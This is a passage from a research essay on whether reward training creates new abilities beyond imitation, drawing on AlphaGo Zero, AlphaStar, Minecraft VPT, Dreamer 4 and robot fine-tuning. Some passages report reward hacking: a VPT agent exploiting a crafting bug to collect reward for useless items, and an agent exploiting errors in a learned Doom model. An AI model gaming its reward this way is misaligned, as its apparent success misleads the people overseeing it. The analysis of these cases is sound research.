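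Reward did help AlphaGo judge the positions that followed. For the version that beat Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated this several times. But reward training had not made the policy network likely to play move 37, which it still gave a probability of one in ten thousand. The move is good evidence that search and a learned estimate of who is winning can find strong moves that an imitated policy almost never plays, but weak evidence that reward training would make the policy itself play them.

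### Learning Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. They gave the program the rules of Go and started it with random weights. In each position of a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations and chose its move from the results. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the share of simulations the search had given each move, and its estimate of who would win was closer to the actual outcome.

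The policy in AlphaGo Zero thus learned by imitating a stronger player, which was the same policy aided by search. The improved policy then made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning provides no such stronger player to imitate. AlphaGo Zero also used random noise to make the search explore. At the start of each search, the noise made up a quarter of P and usually favoured a few arbitrary moves, so the search could still examine in depth a move that the network had given a very low probability.

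After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but began from human games. The match against Master doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used handcrafted features and quick playouts. The AlphaGo Zero paper states that Master's training began with supervised learning from human data, although Andy Okun, reporting on a May 2017 talk by the project's leader, David Silver, wrote that Master had learned entirely from self-play games by its predecessors.

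Silver and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using the same network architecture for both kinds of learning. They trained one network to predict human moves and combined it with search. The resulting player was stronger than the self-taught player at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves, which shows that past a certain point, playing well and playing like a person were different skills.

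During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered by itself five common human joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner. At 47 hours, the joseki it played most often was an invasion that is also common among professionals, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

None of this could have come from human examples, so AlphaGo Zero easily meets the demonstrator standard. It also meets the sampling standard if compared with the random network it started from. If 10 of the 250 moves in each position are sound, a random player makes 75 sound moves in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵, so no feasible number of samples would have included a competent game. Reward, search and repeated updates together can therefore create abilities that the starting policy would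 practically never show, and it is not true in general that an agent can only learn what it already does occasionally.

Search also accounts for much of the finished program's strength. Without lookahead, the 40-day network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program. It was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, which used search on 176 graphics processors. It was about 1,500 points above the 2016 network trained by imitation, though the newer network was larger and better designed. By imitating the results of search, the policy had learned to choose good moves without it. These results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning, with no search to imitate, could have taken the policy nearly as far.

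### AlphaStar and the value of staying close to people

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, is a closer comparison to language models because it did not use search. In StarCraft, players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. An agent has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before learning whether it has won. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training the agents by imitation and then with a policy-gradient method and a KL penalty, much as developers later trained language models.

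The agents first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, near the top of the game's official ladder. Playing anonymously against people, the agents trained only by imitation reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reward training, the agents for the game's three factions had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players.

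This was a far larger improvement than AlphaGo's policy network had made in its one day of reward training. By the rating formula in Vinyals and colleagues, a gap of about 2,350 points means the imitated agent would win only about one game in 58,000 against an opponent at the final agent's level. With budgets of 100 and 10,000 attempts, that would count as creation. But the formula has had little testing on such unequal opponents. A logistic curve, nearly identical for close matches, gives about one win in 1,200, which would fall between the budgets. Either way, a hundred games with the imitated agent would probably have given no sign of how well the final one could play.

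The result is weaker under the demonstrator standard. The final agents had an average rating of 6,053, below the 6,200 minimum for players in the second set of imitation data. In overall strength, reward training mostly closed the gap between the agents trained only by imitation and the best people they had imitated. Those agents could already build every unit in the game, so much of the improvement may have come from timing, control and combinations of behaviours they already had.

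Professional players described AlphaStar's style as unusual. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Diego Schwimer wrote that its strategies and style were "entirely its own", while Dario Wünsch thought its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could achieve in theory. Both had advised the project, and Wünsch was one of the paper's authors. Their comments are expert impressions of style and don't measure how often people had used the same strategies.

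The most informative experiment removed AlphaStar's uses of human data one at a time. To save computing power, Vinyals and colleagues used a single map, a single race and a shorter training run, and compared the agents on a separate rating scale:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reward training with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward training | 1,020 |
| As above, with a KL penalty towards the imitated policy | 1,400 |
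| As above, with human opening strategies as a further guide | 1,540 |

The game's easiest built-in opponent scored 418 on this scale, which was better than the agent trained from scratch on reward. A much longer run might have done better, but DeepMind thought that an agent without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies, even with self-play and a varied set of opponents. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it switches to aircraft, it will do worse at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions that would make the switch worthwhile. In Li and Liu's terms, a barrier separates the two strategies, and human games provide a way across it.

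Reward training without the KL penalty improved the imitated agent by only 84 points, while adding the penalty improved it by another 380. This is more surprising, because a penalty for leaving the imitated policy can't raise the highest achievable win rate. The penalty must have helped the agent search for good strategies. It kept the agent close to human play, so the agent continued to try a wide range of strategies often enough and for long enough to improve them.

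DeepMind explains that simple reward training might make the agent lose strategies because it concentrates on those that are easier to improve. The agent then practises the harder strategies less, so they look even worse by comparison, and it eventually abandons them. The same effect may explain why the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392 when the researchers removed the limit on its speed. They suggest that faster agents may have worked on precise control of their units instead of learning varied strategies.

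AlphaStar also used opponents to prevent narrowing. The full training run produced a league of almost 900 saved agents. The main agents trained to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the league. Some exploiters returned to the imitated policy from time to time, which gave them access to human strategies that the main agents might have stopped using. In the smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. An agent trained only against its current self scored almost as well as the main agents without exploiters, but it was partly replacing old skills with new ones, and it won on average only 46% of games against its hardest past version.

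### Measuring novelty against human play

Two studies examined more systematically whether game programs contain knowledge that people lack. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the expected win rate after each human move with the win rate after the program's choice. They also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data.

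The quality of human Go play changed little for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo's victory, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, but afterwards they scored only about 0.09 points lower. Play improved even when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, so players were not simply copying the program's best moves from memory.

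These results suggest that human players had left good moves unexplored and that strong programs helped them find those moves. But the study measured how novel human moves were, and did not test whether a program had gone beyond its imitation data. It also compared moves from different periods, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed to the results.

Shin and colleagues found that 99% of opening sequences were historically new by move 21, which complicates claims about move 37. By then, nearly every game has reached a position that isn't in the records, so even a weak player's next move creates a new sequence. To show that a program has a new strategy, researchers need a broader comparison, such as checking whether it plays a type of move that works but that people avoid in similar positions.

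In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such broader ideas inside AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by self-play without human games. They developed a method for extracting concepts from the program and selected positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

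Four players is a small sample, and improvement on selected positions doesn't by itself prove that the ideas were new to chess. But the method tests whether the moves reflect an idea that an expert can learn and use, which a count of rare moves can't do. It could also help with the component standard if researchers extracted concepts from a policy after imitation and again after reward training, then checked whether the later concepts were already present. The study can't make that comparison because AlphaZero had no imitation stage.

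### What games supply and ordinary fine-tuning lacks

In self-play, an agent's opponents improve as it does. Two equal players each win about half their games, so wins and losses both remain common however strong they become. In a group of 16 attempts with a 50% chance of success, all 16 have the same result only about once in 33,000 groups. But when a language model almost never answers a fixed question correctly, all the attempts in nearly every group fail, and those groups provide no training signal. For some agents, AlphaStar's league favoured evenly matched opponents by choosing them with probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of winning.

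A game also supplies unlimited new problems with reliable results, because the rules determine the winner of any game the agents play, including games unlike any that people have played. A language model in RLVR, by contrast, usually trains on a limited set of collected questions.

The reward in Go and StarCraft is sparse, arriving only at the end of a game. But the value networks learned from millions of final results to estimate who was winning at every stage. This let the Go agent's search compare moves long before a game ended, and it let AlphaStar reinforce good decisions even in games it lost. DeepSeek trained R1 without such an estimate for the steps within an answer.

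Search lets an agent consider more possibilities before each update. DeepSeek's run used about 5.3 million rollouts, and AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used a similar number of games, 4.9 million. But with about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero examined roughly 1.2 trillion continuations. Earlier results also guided its search, while the rollouts in a group for DeepSeek-R1 were independent samples from the same policy.

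AlphaStar's gains show that search is not essential. They also weaken the argument by Yue and colleagues that reward training adds little to language models because the number of possible answers is so large. StarCraft offers far more actions at each step than a language model has tokens in its vocabulary, although many of those actions have nearly the same effect. Starting from human play made the problem manageable, and reward training still improved the agent well beyond that starting point. But AlphaStar trained for 44 days against a changing league, so its success doesn't show what reward would achieve on a fixed set of problems. Chess language models that learn from human games and then from reward, without search or self-play, are a closer test of that.

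## Minecraft agents that began from human play

In 2022, OpenAI published a Minecraft agent that was trained more like a language model than AlphaStar was. Video PreTraining, or VPT, first imitated a large and mixed collection of online videos, then trained on reward without search, opponents or a league. Minecraft players explore a landscape made of blocks, dig up materials, and make tools that let them dig up better materials. A long chain of such steps leads from the first piece of wood to a diamond pickaxe, so researchers can see which steps reward training built on and where progress stopped.

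### Imitating unlabelled videos

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the player's actions, but a video does not show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each frame of a video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network also receives the frames that come after the action. It correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not been trained on.

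The team then searched for videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of footage. They kept about 70,000 after removing footage that showed other versions of the game, logos or a picture of the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to imitate them.

The policy played with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, as a person would, so it would be almost impossible for it to learn the game by chance. To get one log from a tree, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A policy that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

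The imitated policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make planks. It could sometimes make a crafting table, which players need for most tools and a proficient player can make in about 50 seconds. Over 2,500 one-hour games, it averaged 0.19 crafting tables per game, while the paid players averaged 5.44. It got no further along the chain of tools. If it made no wooden pickaxe in those games, it might still make one as often as about once in 800 games.

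### Cloning on narrower data

Baker and colleagues next tested how much imitation alone could improve the policy. They trained it further on two smaller datasets, both from the start of the game. One was a subset of the 70,000 hours of video that the policy had already imitated, which they found with phrases such as "let's play episode 1". After training on this subset, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but the researchers saw only a refinement of existing skills and no new behaviours.

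The other dataset contained about 420 hours of new recordings of paid players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. Training on these recordings had a much larger effect. The policy made 213 times as many crafting tables, and for the first time it made wooden tools, used them to mine stone, and made stone tools. A proficient player needs 2.3 minutes and about 2,790 actions to make stone tools.

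The new skills came from the recordings, in which many players began by making a wooden pickaxe and stone tools, although their task was to build a house. A behaviour can therefore go from absent to regular without any reward, so such a change does not by itself show that reward has created a new ability.

The broad videos had also prepared the policy to learn these skills. Models trained on less video before the house-building data did not learn to make stone tools, although they were also smaller, which may be part of the reason. The imitated policy's play stopped improving a third of the way through its training on the videos, but later versions continued to gain more from the house-building data, so the extra training had taught the policy something that did not show in its play.

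The size of the network had a similar effect. After imitating only the broad videos, a version with 71 million parameters made some wooden tools, but the largest version did not. After further training on house-building, the largest version was the best. Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have adapted too closely to the look of online videos. If so, they had skills they couldn't use because the test game looked different. Ranking these networks by samples of their play would have given the wrong order for their value as starting points for further training.

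### Reward for every item on the way

For reward training, the researchers used a version with 248 million parameters. The agent started each ten-minute episode in a new world with no possessions. Its goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The researchers listed the items a player would need along the way. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth up to 1 point in total, and each kind of iron item up to 4. All the items needed before the first diamond were worth 24 points together. Each diamond added 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe 8, without limit.

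Rewards for intermediate items give an agent feedback before it completes the whole task, but they can also mislead it. For example, the quickest way to collect stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe. This leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs the table to make a stone pickaxe.

Training lasted six days and covered about 1.4 million episodes according to the paper's appendix, or 1.3 million according to its main text. Baker and colleagues compared four versions:

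| Starting policy | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Occasional sticks from leaves |
| Broad imitated policy, with KL penalty | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game policy, without KL penalty | At most about 4 | Crafting tables |
| Early-game policy, with KL penalty | 25 | Diamond pickaxe |

The early-game policy had been trained further on the "episode 1" videos. Its version without a penalty learned to collect four kinds of item, and the figure of about 4 is the most it could earn from them. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are large.

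The best agent did about as well as people on most of the task. The researchers compared it with paid players who had the same goal:

| Item | Reward-trained agent | Paid players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

About four in five of the players who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, but the agent made it in only about one in eight of the episodes in which it found a diamond. The pickaxe requires three diamonds, so the agent may have run out of time or diamonds in some of these episodes. It also had the fewest chances to practise this last step, because even at the end of training it found no diamond in four out of five episodes.

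*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the trained agent's internal workings, reports similar success rates and describes the agent's behaviour as very consistent. At the start of an episode, the agent goes to the nearest tree and chops four logs, then works through the list by crafting and mining.

### How the KL penalty helped

Without the KL penalty, the early-game policy stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already obtain before it received any reward. This run is a case of selection, because training made existing behaviour more frequent and did not lead the policy to any later items in the crafting sequence.

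Baker and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses previously learned skills while training on something else. The videos had probably taught the agent something about making a wooden pickaxe, but it could not earn a reward for making one until it had wood and a crafting table. Training improved the first steps but did nothing to preserve the later ones, so the agent had lost those skills by the time it could have used them.

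The KL penalty discouraged the agent from losing these skills. Many reinforcement learning programs encourage exploration by rewarding agents for acting more randomly, but random key presses rarely help in a task that requires thousands of correct actions. Baker and colleagues replaced this bonus with the penalty, so that the agent would follow the policy learned by imitation when expected rewards didn't favour any particular action. This made it more likely to find the next useful step by chance.

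Baker and colleagues' penalty also differs from the one in the formula for the optimum. As the paper writes it, the divergence runs from the imitated policy to the trained one, so it grows without limit as training pushes the probability of an action that the imitated policy sometimes takes towards zero. Suppose the imitated policy opens a menu 1% of the time in some situation. If training eliminated this action completely, the penalty in the formula would be only about 0.01 nats. Baker and colleagues' penalty would already be about 0.08 nats if training reduced the action's probability to one in a million. Their version therefore gives much better protection to rare behaviour that may become useful later.

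A strong penalty prevented the agent from pursuing reward, and a weak one failed to protect its skills. The penalty's coefficient started at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, to about 0.027. This let the agent move further from human play once it had learned how to earn reward.

The comparison with the agent trained without the penalty is not quite fair, because that agent used a lower learning rate. At the standard rate, it did not even learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five rates and used the best, which was about one-seventh of the standard. Slower learning may account for some of the difference. Even so, AlphaStar also improved much more with a KL penalty than without one, and in both games a penalty for departing from human behaviour helped the agent go further beyond its initial abilities.

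### Why the broad policy got stuck

Reward training taught the broad imitated policy every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces. A reward of about 13 fits this, since the wooden and stone items are worth 8 points and the ore 4. The agent failed at the next step, smelting the ore into ingots. Baker and colleagues think it failed because the imitated policy was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even when it had the ore and a furnace.

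This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. Each training round used about 350 episodes, so an event that happens once in 100,000 episodes would appear in only about one round in 290. Even then, it would be a single success among hundreds of episodes that earned reward for other things. But Baker and colleagues present rarity only as the likely cause, and the result shows only that the agent did not learn to smelt.

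*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, gives a different explanation. Jeff Clune co-wrote it and also worked on VPT. According to this account, the agent found a bug in the game. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory without using up any materials. The item was useless, but the reward program counted it. The agent therefore collected the reward for crafting tables it could not use, and never learned even the steps that lead to a first pickaxe. The early-game policy avoided this problem, perhaps because its videos had given it a stronger habit of making tables properly.

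The two accounts almost certainly describe different runs. Iron ore yields nothing unless the player mines it with a stone pickaxe or a better one, so an agent that had never made a real pickaxe could not have obtained any. The 2022 paper is the better source for the published run because it charts the items that the agent collected during training. Dharna and colleagues may be describing another attempt. They also say that VPT was trained with rewards to build a house and run a farm, but the 2022 paper describes such training only for the diamond pickaxe.

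If the imitated policy smelted too rarely for reward to reinforce it, the agent failed as expected under the view that reinforcement fine-tuning only selects among imitated behaviours. If the agent was instead collecting false rewards, it failed because of a faulty scoring rule, and the result is no evidence about how rare a success can be before training misses it.

A preliminary experiment gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers trained both the house-building policy and the early-game policy on reward, using the same settings. The house-building policy could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first. But after 800,000 episodes, the early-game policy was slightly ahead and showed signs of smelting iron. The people who recorded the house-building data were told to use only dirt, wood, sand and wooden or stone tools, so they had little reason to smelt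 anything. The early-game videos had no such restriction and probably included more smelting. If so, the policy that had seen more of the later steps was the better starting point, even though it could do less before training on reward.

### A new sequence of familiar steps

One argument that reward training creates abilities is that the full sequence was so unlikely at the start. By the figures for the larger network, the early-game policy made about half a crafting table per hour, or about 0.08 in ten minutes. An iron pickaxe takes five more steps: making a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, an iron ingot and the iron pickaxe itself. If the policy took each of these steps one time in ten after completing the one before, it would make an iron pickaxe about once in 1.25 million episodes. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and probably a generous one for a policy that had not made even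 the wooden pickaxe. After reward training, the policy made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes. This counts as creation with a budget of either 100 or 10,000 attempts, and it would still count if the true starting rate were 100 times the estimate.

A later test supports the low estimate. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports results from one-hour games for the early-game policy without reward training. The policy obtained sticks in 53% of games but hardly anything beyond that. It got small amounts of stone, iron ore and iron ingots only by luck, for example from treasure chests or when an exploding monster broke the blocks. Counting items would therefore suggest that the policy could occasionally smelt iron, when it had only found the ingots.

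The case for selection is stronger under the component standard. The videos contained people mining, crafting and using furnaces, and Baker and colleagues suggest the policy had some hidden ability to smelt iron even though it never showed the whole sequence. People also supplied most of the plan by rewarding the agent for collecting each item on a list. On this view, reward training joined steps the policy had already learned, at least in part, and made each of them reliable.

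The agent developed some habits that were not directly rewarded. It learned to mine in efficient patterns, explore caves, and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. The researchers had rewarded coal because it is useful as fuel, but the agent rarely burned it. Instead, it sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes once it was ready to make iron tools. The researchers had not planned this, but it may have been in the videos, since human players can do the same. To show that the trick was new, someone would have to search the 70,000 hours of video for it.

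The comparison with people doesn't show whether the agent surpassed its demonstrators either. The agent made iron pickaxes more often than the paid players did, but most of its demonstrators were the players in the online videos, who weren't trying to make a pickaxe within ten minutes. VPT is good evidence of composition, because reward training led the agent to routinely complete a sequence that the policy trained only by imitation would almost never have completed, using steps that probably came from people.

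### What the agent stopped doing

The agent's behaviour became less varied as it learned this routine. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several Minecraft agents on 30 tasks, including collecting materials, building, exploring and surviving. Each agent produced ten short videos per task, and experienced players judged which of two videos showed the better performance. The early-game policy ranked above the version with reward training. Cai and colleagues write that the reward-trained version had lost most skills outside the path to diamonds and began by looking for trees wherever they placed it.

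This is to be expected when a single goal is rewarded, especially as the penalty that protected other behaviour weakened during training. But the observation is general, with no figures for individual skills before and after fine-tuning. The test also doesn't distinguish between losing a skill and no longer using it. Neither version of VPT can take instructions, so nobody could ask the agent to build a snow golem and see whether it still could. A language model that stops giving a certain kind of answer may still give it in response to a different prompt, but VPT can't be checked this way.

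The reward-trained version can be the worse starting point for building an agent with many abilities. STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions, starts from the early-game policy rather than the version that could find diamonds.

### Diamonds without human play

Reward training can reach diamonds without human examples, even though the agent that started from random weights in VPT's experiments earned almost no reward. DreamerV3, an agent from a team led by Hafner, found diamonds without any human data. It practised partly in the game and partly inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action.

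But DreamerV3 had simpler actions. It could craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse. A random policy is far more likely to choose the right command than to make the right series of mouse movements. The two agents also used different learning methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that VPT needed human videos largely to learn how to operate the game, and that an agent with easier controls can learn to get diamonds by itself if it is rewarded for the steps along the way.

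### Cloning and reward from the same recordings

VPT's reward training gave the agent about 230,000 hours of new experience in the game as well as rewards. Hafner and colleagues removed this advantage in the 2025 study. Their agent, Dreamer 4, used a mouse and keyboard and learned entirely from recordings, without any practice in the real game.

The recordings contain 2,541 hours of play from OpenAI's paid players. Hafner and colleagues describe this as 100 times less data than VPT used, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. VPT imitated only 70,000 hours, which is about 28 times as much as the recordings contain.

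Training had three stages. First, a world model learned to predict the next frames of a recording from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Next, the network learned by behavioural cloning to choose actions for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and to predict when a task was complete. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, where the network predicted the results of each action and the reward. Training raised the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while a KL penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one.

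The cloned and reward-trained policies learned from the same recordings, so any difference between them must come from how they used the data. In tests of 1,000 one-hour games, practice inside the world model raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, and for diamonds from 0.0% to 0.7%. The relative gains were larger for items further along the chain.

The reward-trained policy found diamonds in seven of 1,000 games, while the cloned policy found none. If both policies had been equally good, all seven successes would have gone to the reward-trained one less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the ability may not be new. A cloned policy with a success rate of 0.1% would still find no diamonds in 1,000 games more than a third of the time, and a test with 10,000 games might well have found some. A success rate of 0.7% is also far from reliable, and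 the definition of creation requires reliability.

Much of the improvement could have come from small gains at many steps. If getting an iron pickaxe takes eight steps, a 7% relative increase in the success rate of each would raise the overall rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. Wang and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to language models. Reward training may also have made the policy better at finding a diamond once it had the pickaxe. If both policies had been equally likely to do so, the chance that the reward-trained policy would find all seven diamonds was only about 4%, though seven diamonds are too few to provide more than weak evidence.

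The design of Dreamer 4 supports the view that it mostly improved skills it had already learned from people. During tests, a fixed list of tasks guided both policies towards diamonds, so neither had to work out the order of the steps. Training on reward changed only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward, and left the large network behind them frozen. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole network helped only slightly more. The policy therefore had most of the knowledge of the game it needed before it received any reward.

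The third feature is where practice began. VPT had to start each episode in a new world and could practise smelting only after it had found ore and built a furnace. Dreamer 4 began its imagined episodes from moments in the recordings, including moments when a player was about to complete a task. It could therefore practise the last steps before it had learned to reach them, without waiting for a rare chain of successes. Human play gave it starting points as well as examples to imitate.

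An agent that trains in a world model instead of the real game can learn strategies that exploit the model's errors. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an agent practised inside a learned model of the video game Doom and found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs. Reward produced this behaviour, which no demonstrator had shown, but it worked only because the model was wrong. The KL penalty in Dreamer 4 discourages such strategies by keeping the policy close to human behaviour. VPT did not need this protection because each of its 1.4 million episodes took place in the real game, where a strategy that relied on a false prediction would have failed.

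## Other games and robots trained on demonstrations

Researchers are unlikely to search 70,000 hours of Minecraft video to check whether a trick was already in it. Robot training sets can be much easier to check, because they may contain only a few hundred recordings of a single task, done the same way each time. If a robot does the task differently after reward training, it did not copy the new method from those recordings.

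### A robot that pushed instead of grasping

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model represents movements as tokens, so it can learn from reward much as a language model does. The researchers first trained it by behavioural cloning on 1,000 demonstrations of each task in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots. They then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it failed.

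In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reward training, the robot pushed the can into place instead, and its success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. It also learned to push in two tasks that involved placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut", meaning a shortcut by pushing.

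The robot could change its method because the reward depended only on where the can ended up. Rewards for intermediate steps tie an agent to the method its designer had in mind. If the researchers had also rewarded the robot for grasping the can, as Baker and colleagues rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, they would have discouraged it from pushing.

Pushing and grasping earned the same reward when they worked, so pushing probably took over because it worked more often. If grasping succeeded 28% of the time and pushing 60%, but the robot hardly ever pushed, the average reward would be about 0.28. Pushes would score 0.32 above this on average, while grasps would score close to it, so each update would tend to make pushing more common. This is only a likely explanation, because Li and colleagues don't give separate success rates for the two methods.

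Pushcut clearly meets the demonstrator standard, since none of the 1,000 demonstrations contained a push. But the demonstrator was probably a program, because RoboTwin 2.0 is also a data generator. It is easy to show more variety than a program that always grasps, whereas a person would already know that pushing a can across a table is possible.

It is less clear whether pushcut meets the sampling standard, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the cloned policy pushed the can before reward training. That policy failed in 72% of its tests, and a robot that misses its grasp can easily knock the can, so some missed grasps may have moved it to the right place. Each training step used 512 rollouts, eight in each of 64 scenes. If training lasted 300 steps, as in the runs the researchers plot for another set of tasks, it included about 150,000 rollouts. A successful push that happened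 once in 10,000 attempts would then have appeared about 15 times.

The researchers also made rare movements more common during training by sampling at a temperature of 1.6. If one action has a probability of 99.99% and the only alternative has 0.01%, this raises the alternative to about 0.3%. In tests, the robot always took its most probable action. The cloned policy could therefore have pushed occasionally in training but never in tests. Settling this would require running the cloned policy many thousands of times at the training temperature and counting the pushes.

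### How good the imitated policy had to be

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on five tasks with fewer demonstrations. Without any demonstrations of these tasks, the model failed at all five, although it had learned from a large collection of other data. Reward training left every success rate at zero because there were no successes to reinforce.

With 100 demonstrations per task, the cloned policy succeeded often enough for reward training to help:

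| Task | 100 demonstrations, before and after reward training | 1,000 demonstrations, before and after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a pot | 9.4% to 51.6% | 28.1% to 61.2% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 7.8% to 25.0% | 37.5% to 45.3% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 7.8% to 27.2% | 28.7% to 37.5% |
| Place a phone on a stand | 10.1% to 18.8% | 17.1% to 39.6% |
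| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% to 4.3% | 29.7% to 68.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward training brings little improvement when the initial success rate is below a threshold. The bottle task fits this view. At a success rate of 1.2%, only about one group of eight attempts in eleven contains a success, compared with more than nine groups in ten at 29.7%. The researchers discarded groups whose attempts all had the same result and kept sampling until the batch was full, so a weak start made training slower and required more sampling even when learning was still possible.

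But the evidence for a threshold between zero and 10% comes mostly from this one task. The initial success rate also predicts the improvement poorly. With 100 demonstrations, the can and phone tasks started at almost the same level, yet the can task gained 42 points and the phone task only 9. The highest starting rate in the table, 37.5%, was followed by one of the smallest gains. The improvement also seems to depend on how easily the robot can find a better method, which in the can task was pushing.

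On LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, a policy cloned from a single demonstration of each task was enough for reward training to start from. On the ten longest tasks, reward training raised the cloned policy's average success rate from 17.3% to 91.7%, higher than the 86.5% achieved by cloning 50 demonstrations of each task without reward. An agent that succeeds 17.3% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 85% of the time, so most of this improvement looks like selection, unless the average includes tasks on which the cloned policy never succeeded.

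### Real robots

Pushcut happened in a simulator, where a robot can practise hundreds of thousands of times. Li and colleagues also took policies trained only in simulation and tested them on two real robot arms, with 50 trials of each of four tasks. Reward training raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%. For picking up a bottle, the rate rose from 0% to 14%. A policy with no successes in 50 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the test can't show that the ability was absent before reward training.

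The researchers attribute the improvement with the bottle to precision, because the bottle falls over unless the arm is well aligned on the first attempt. The robot uses the same method more reliably. The real-world tasks did not include any in which the simulated robot had learned to push, and the researchers report only success rates, so the results provide no evidence that reward training made a real robot faster or changed its strategy.

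The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a method that makes the difference between reliability and strategy easier to see. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model trained on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections. A value function estimates how good each situation is, and the model learns to imitate recorded actions together with a label for whether each one had a high advantage. When the robot is working, it receives the "good" label as an input and chooses actions accordingly. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned this perfectly chooses action a in situation s with probability

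π(a | s, good) = π(a | s) · P(good | s, a) / P(good | s).

If 30% of the recorded actions in a situation have the "good" label, no action can become more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely as it was in the recordings. One round of this training can make a robot quicker and more reliable by favouring the best recorded actions, but it can't make an action common if the recordings hardly contain it. A new strategy would need several rounds of practice, generalisation by the network, or a correction that shows the robot what to do. In the last case, the strategy would come from a demonstrator.

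A developer can amplify the label's effect while the robot is working, but Physical Intelligence warns that strong amplification pushes actions to the extremes of the learned distribution and makes the robot behave aggressively. Training with a very weak KL penalty similarly concentrates probability on whatever scored best.

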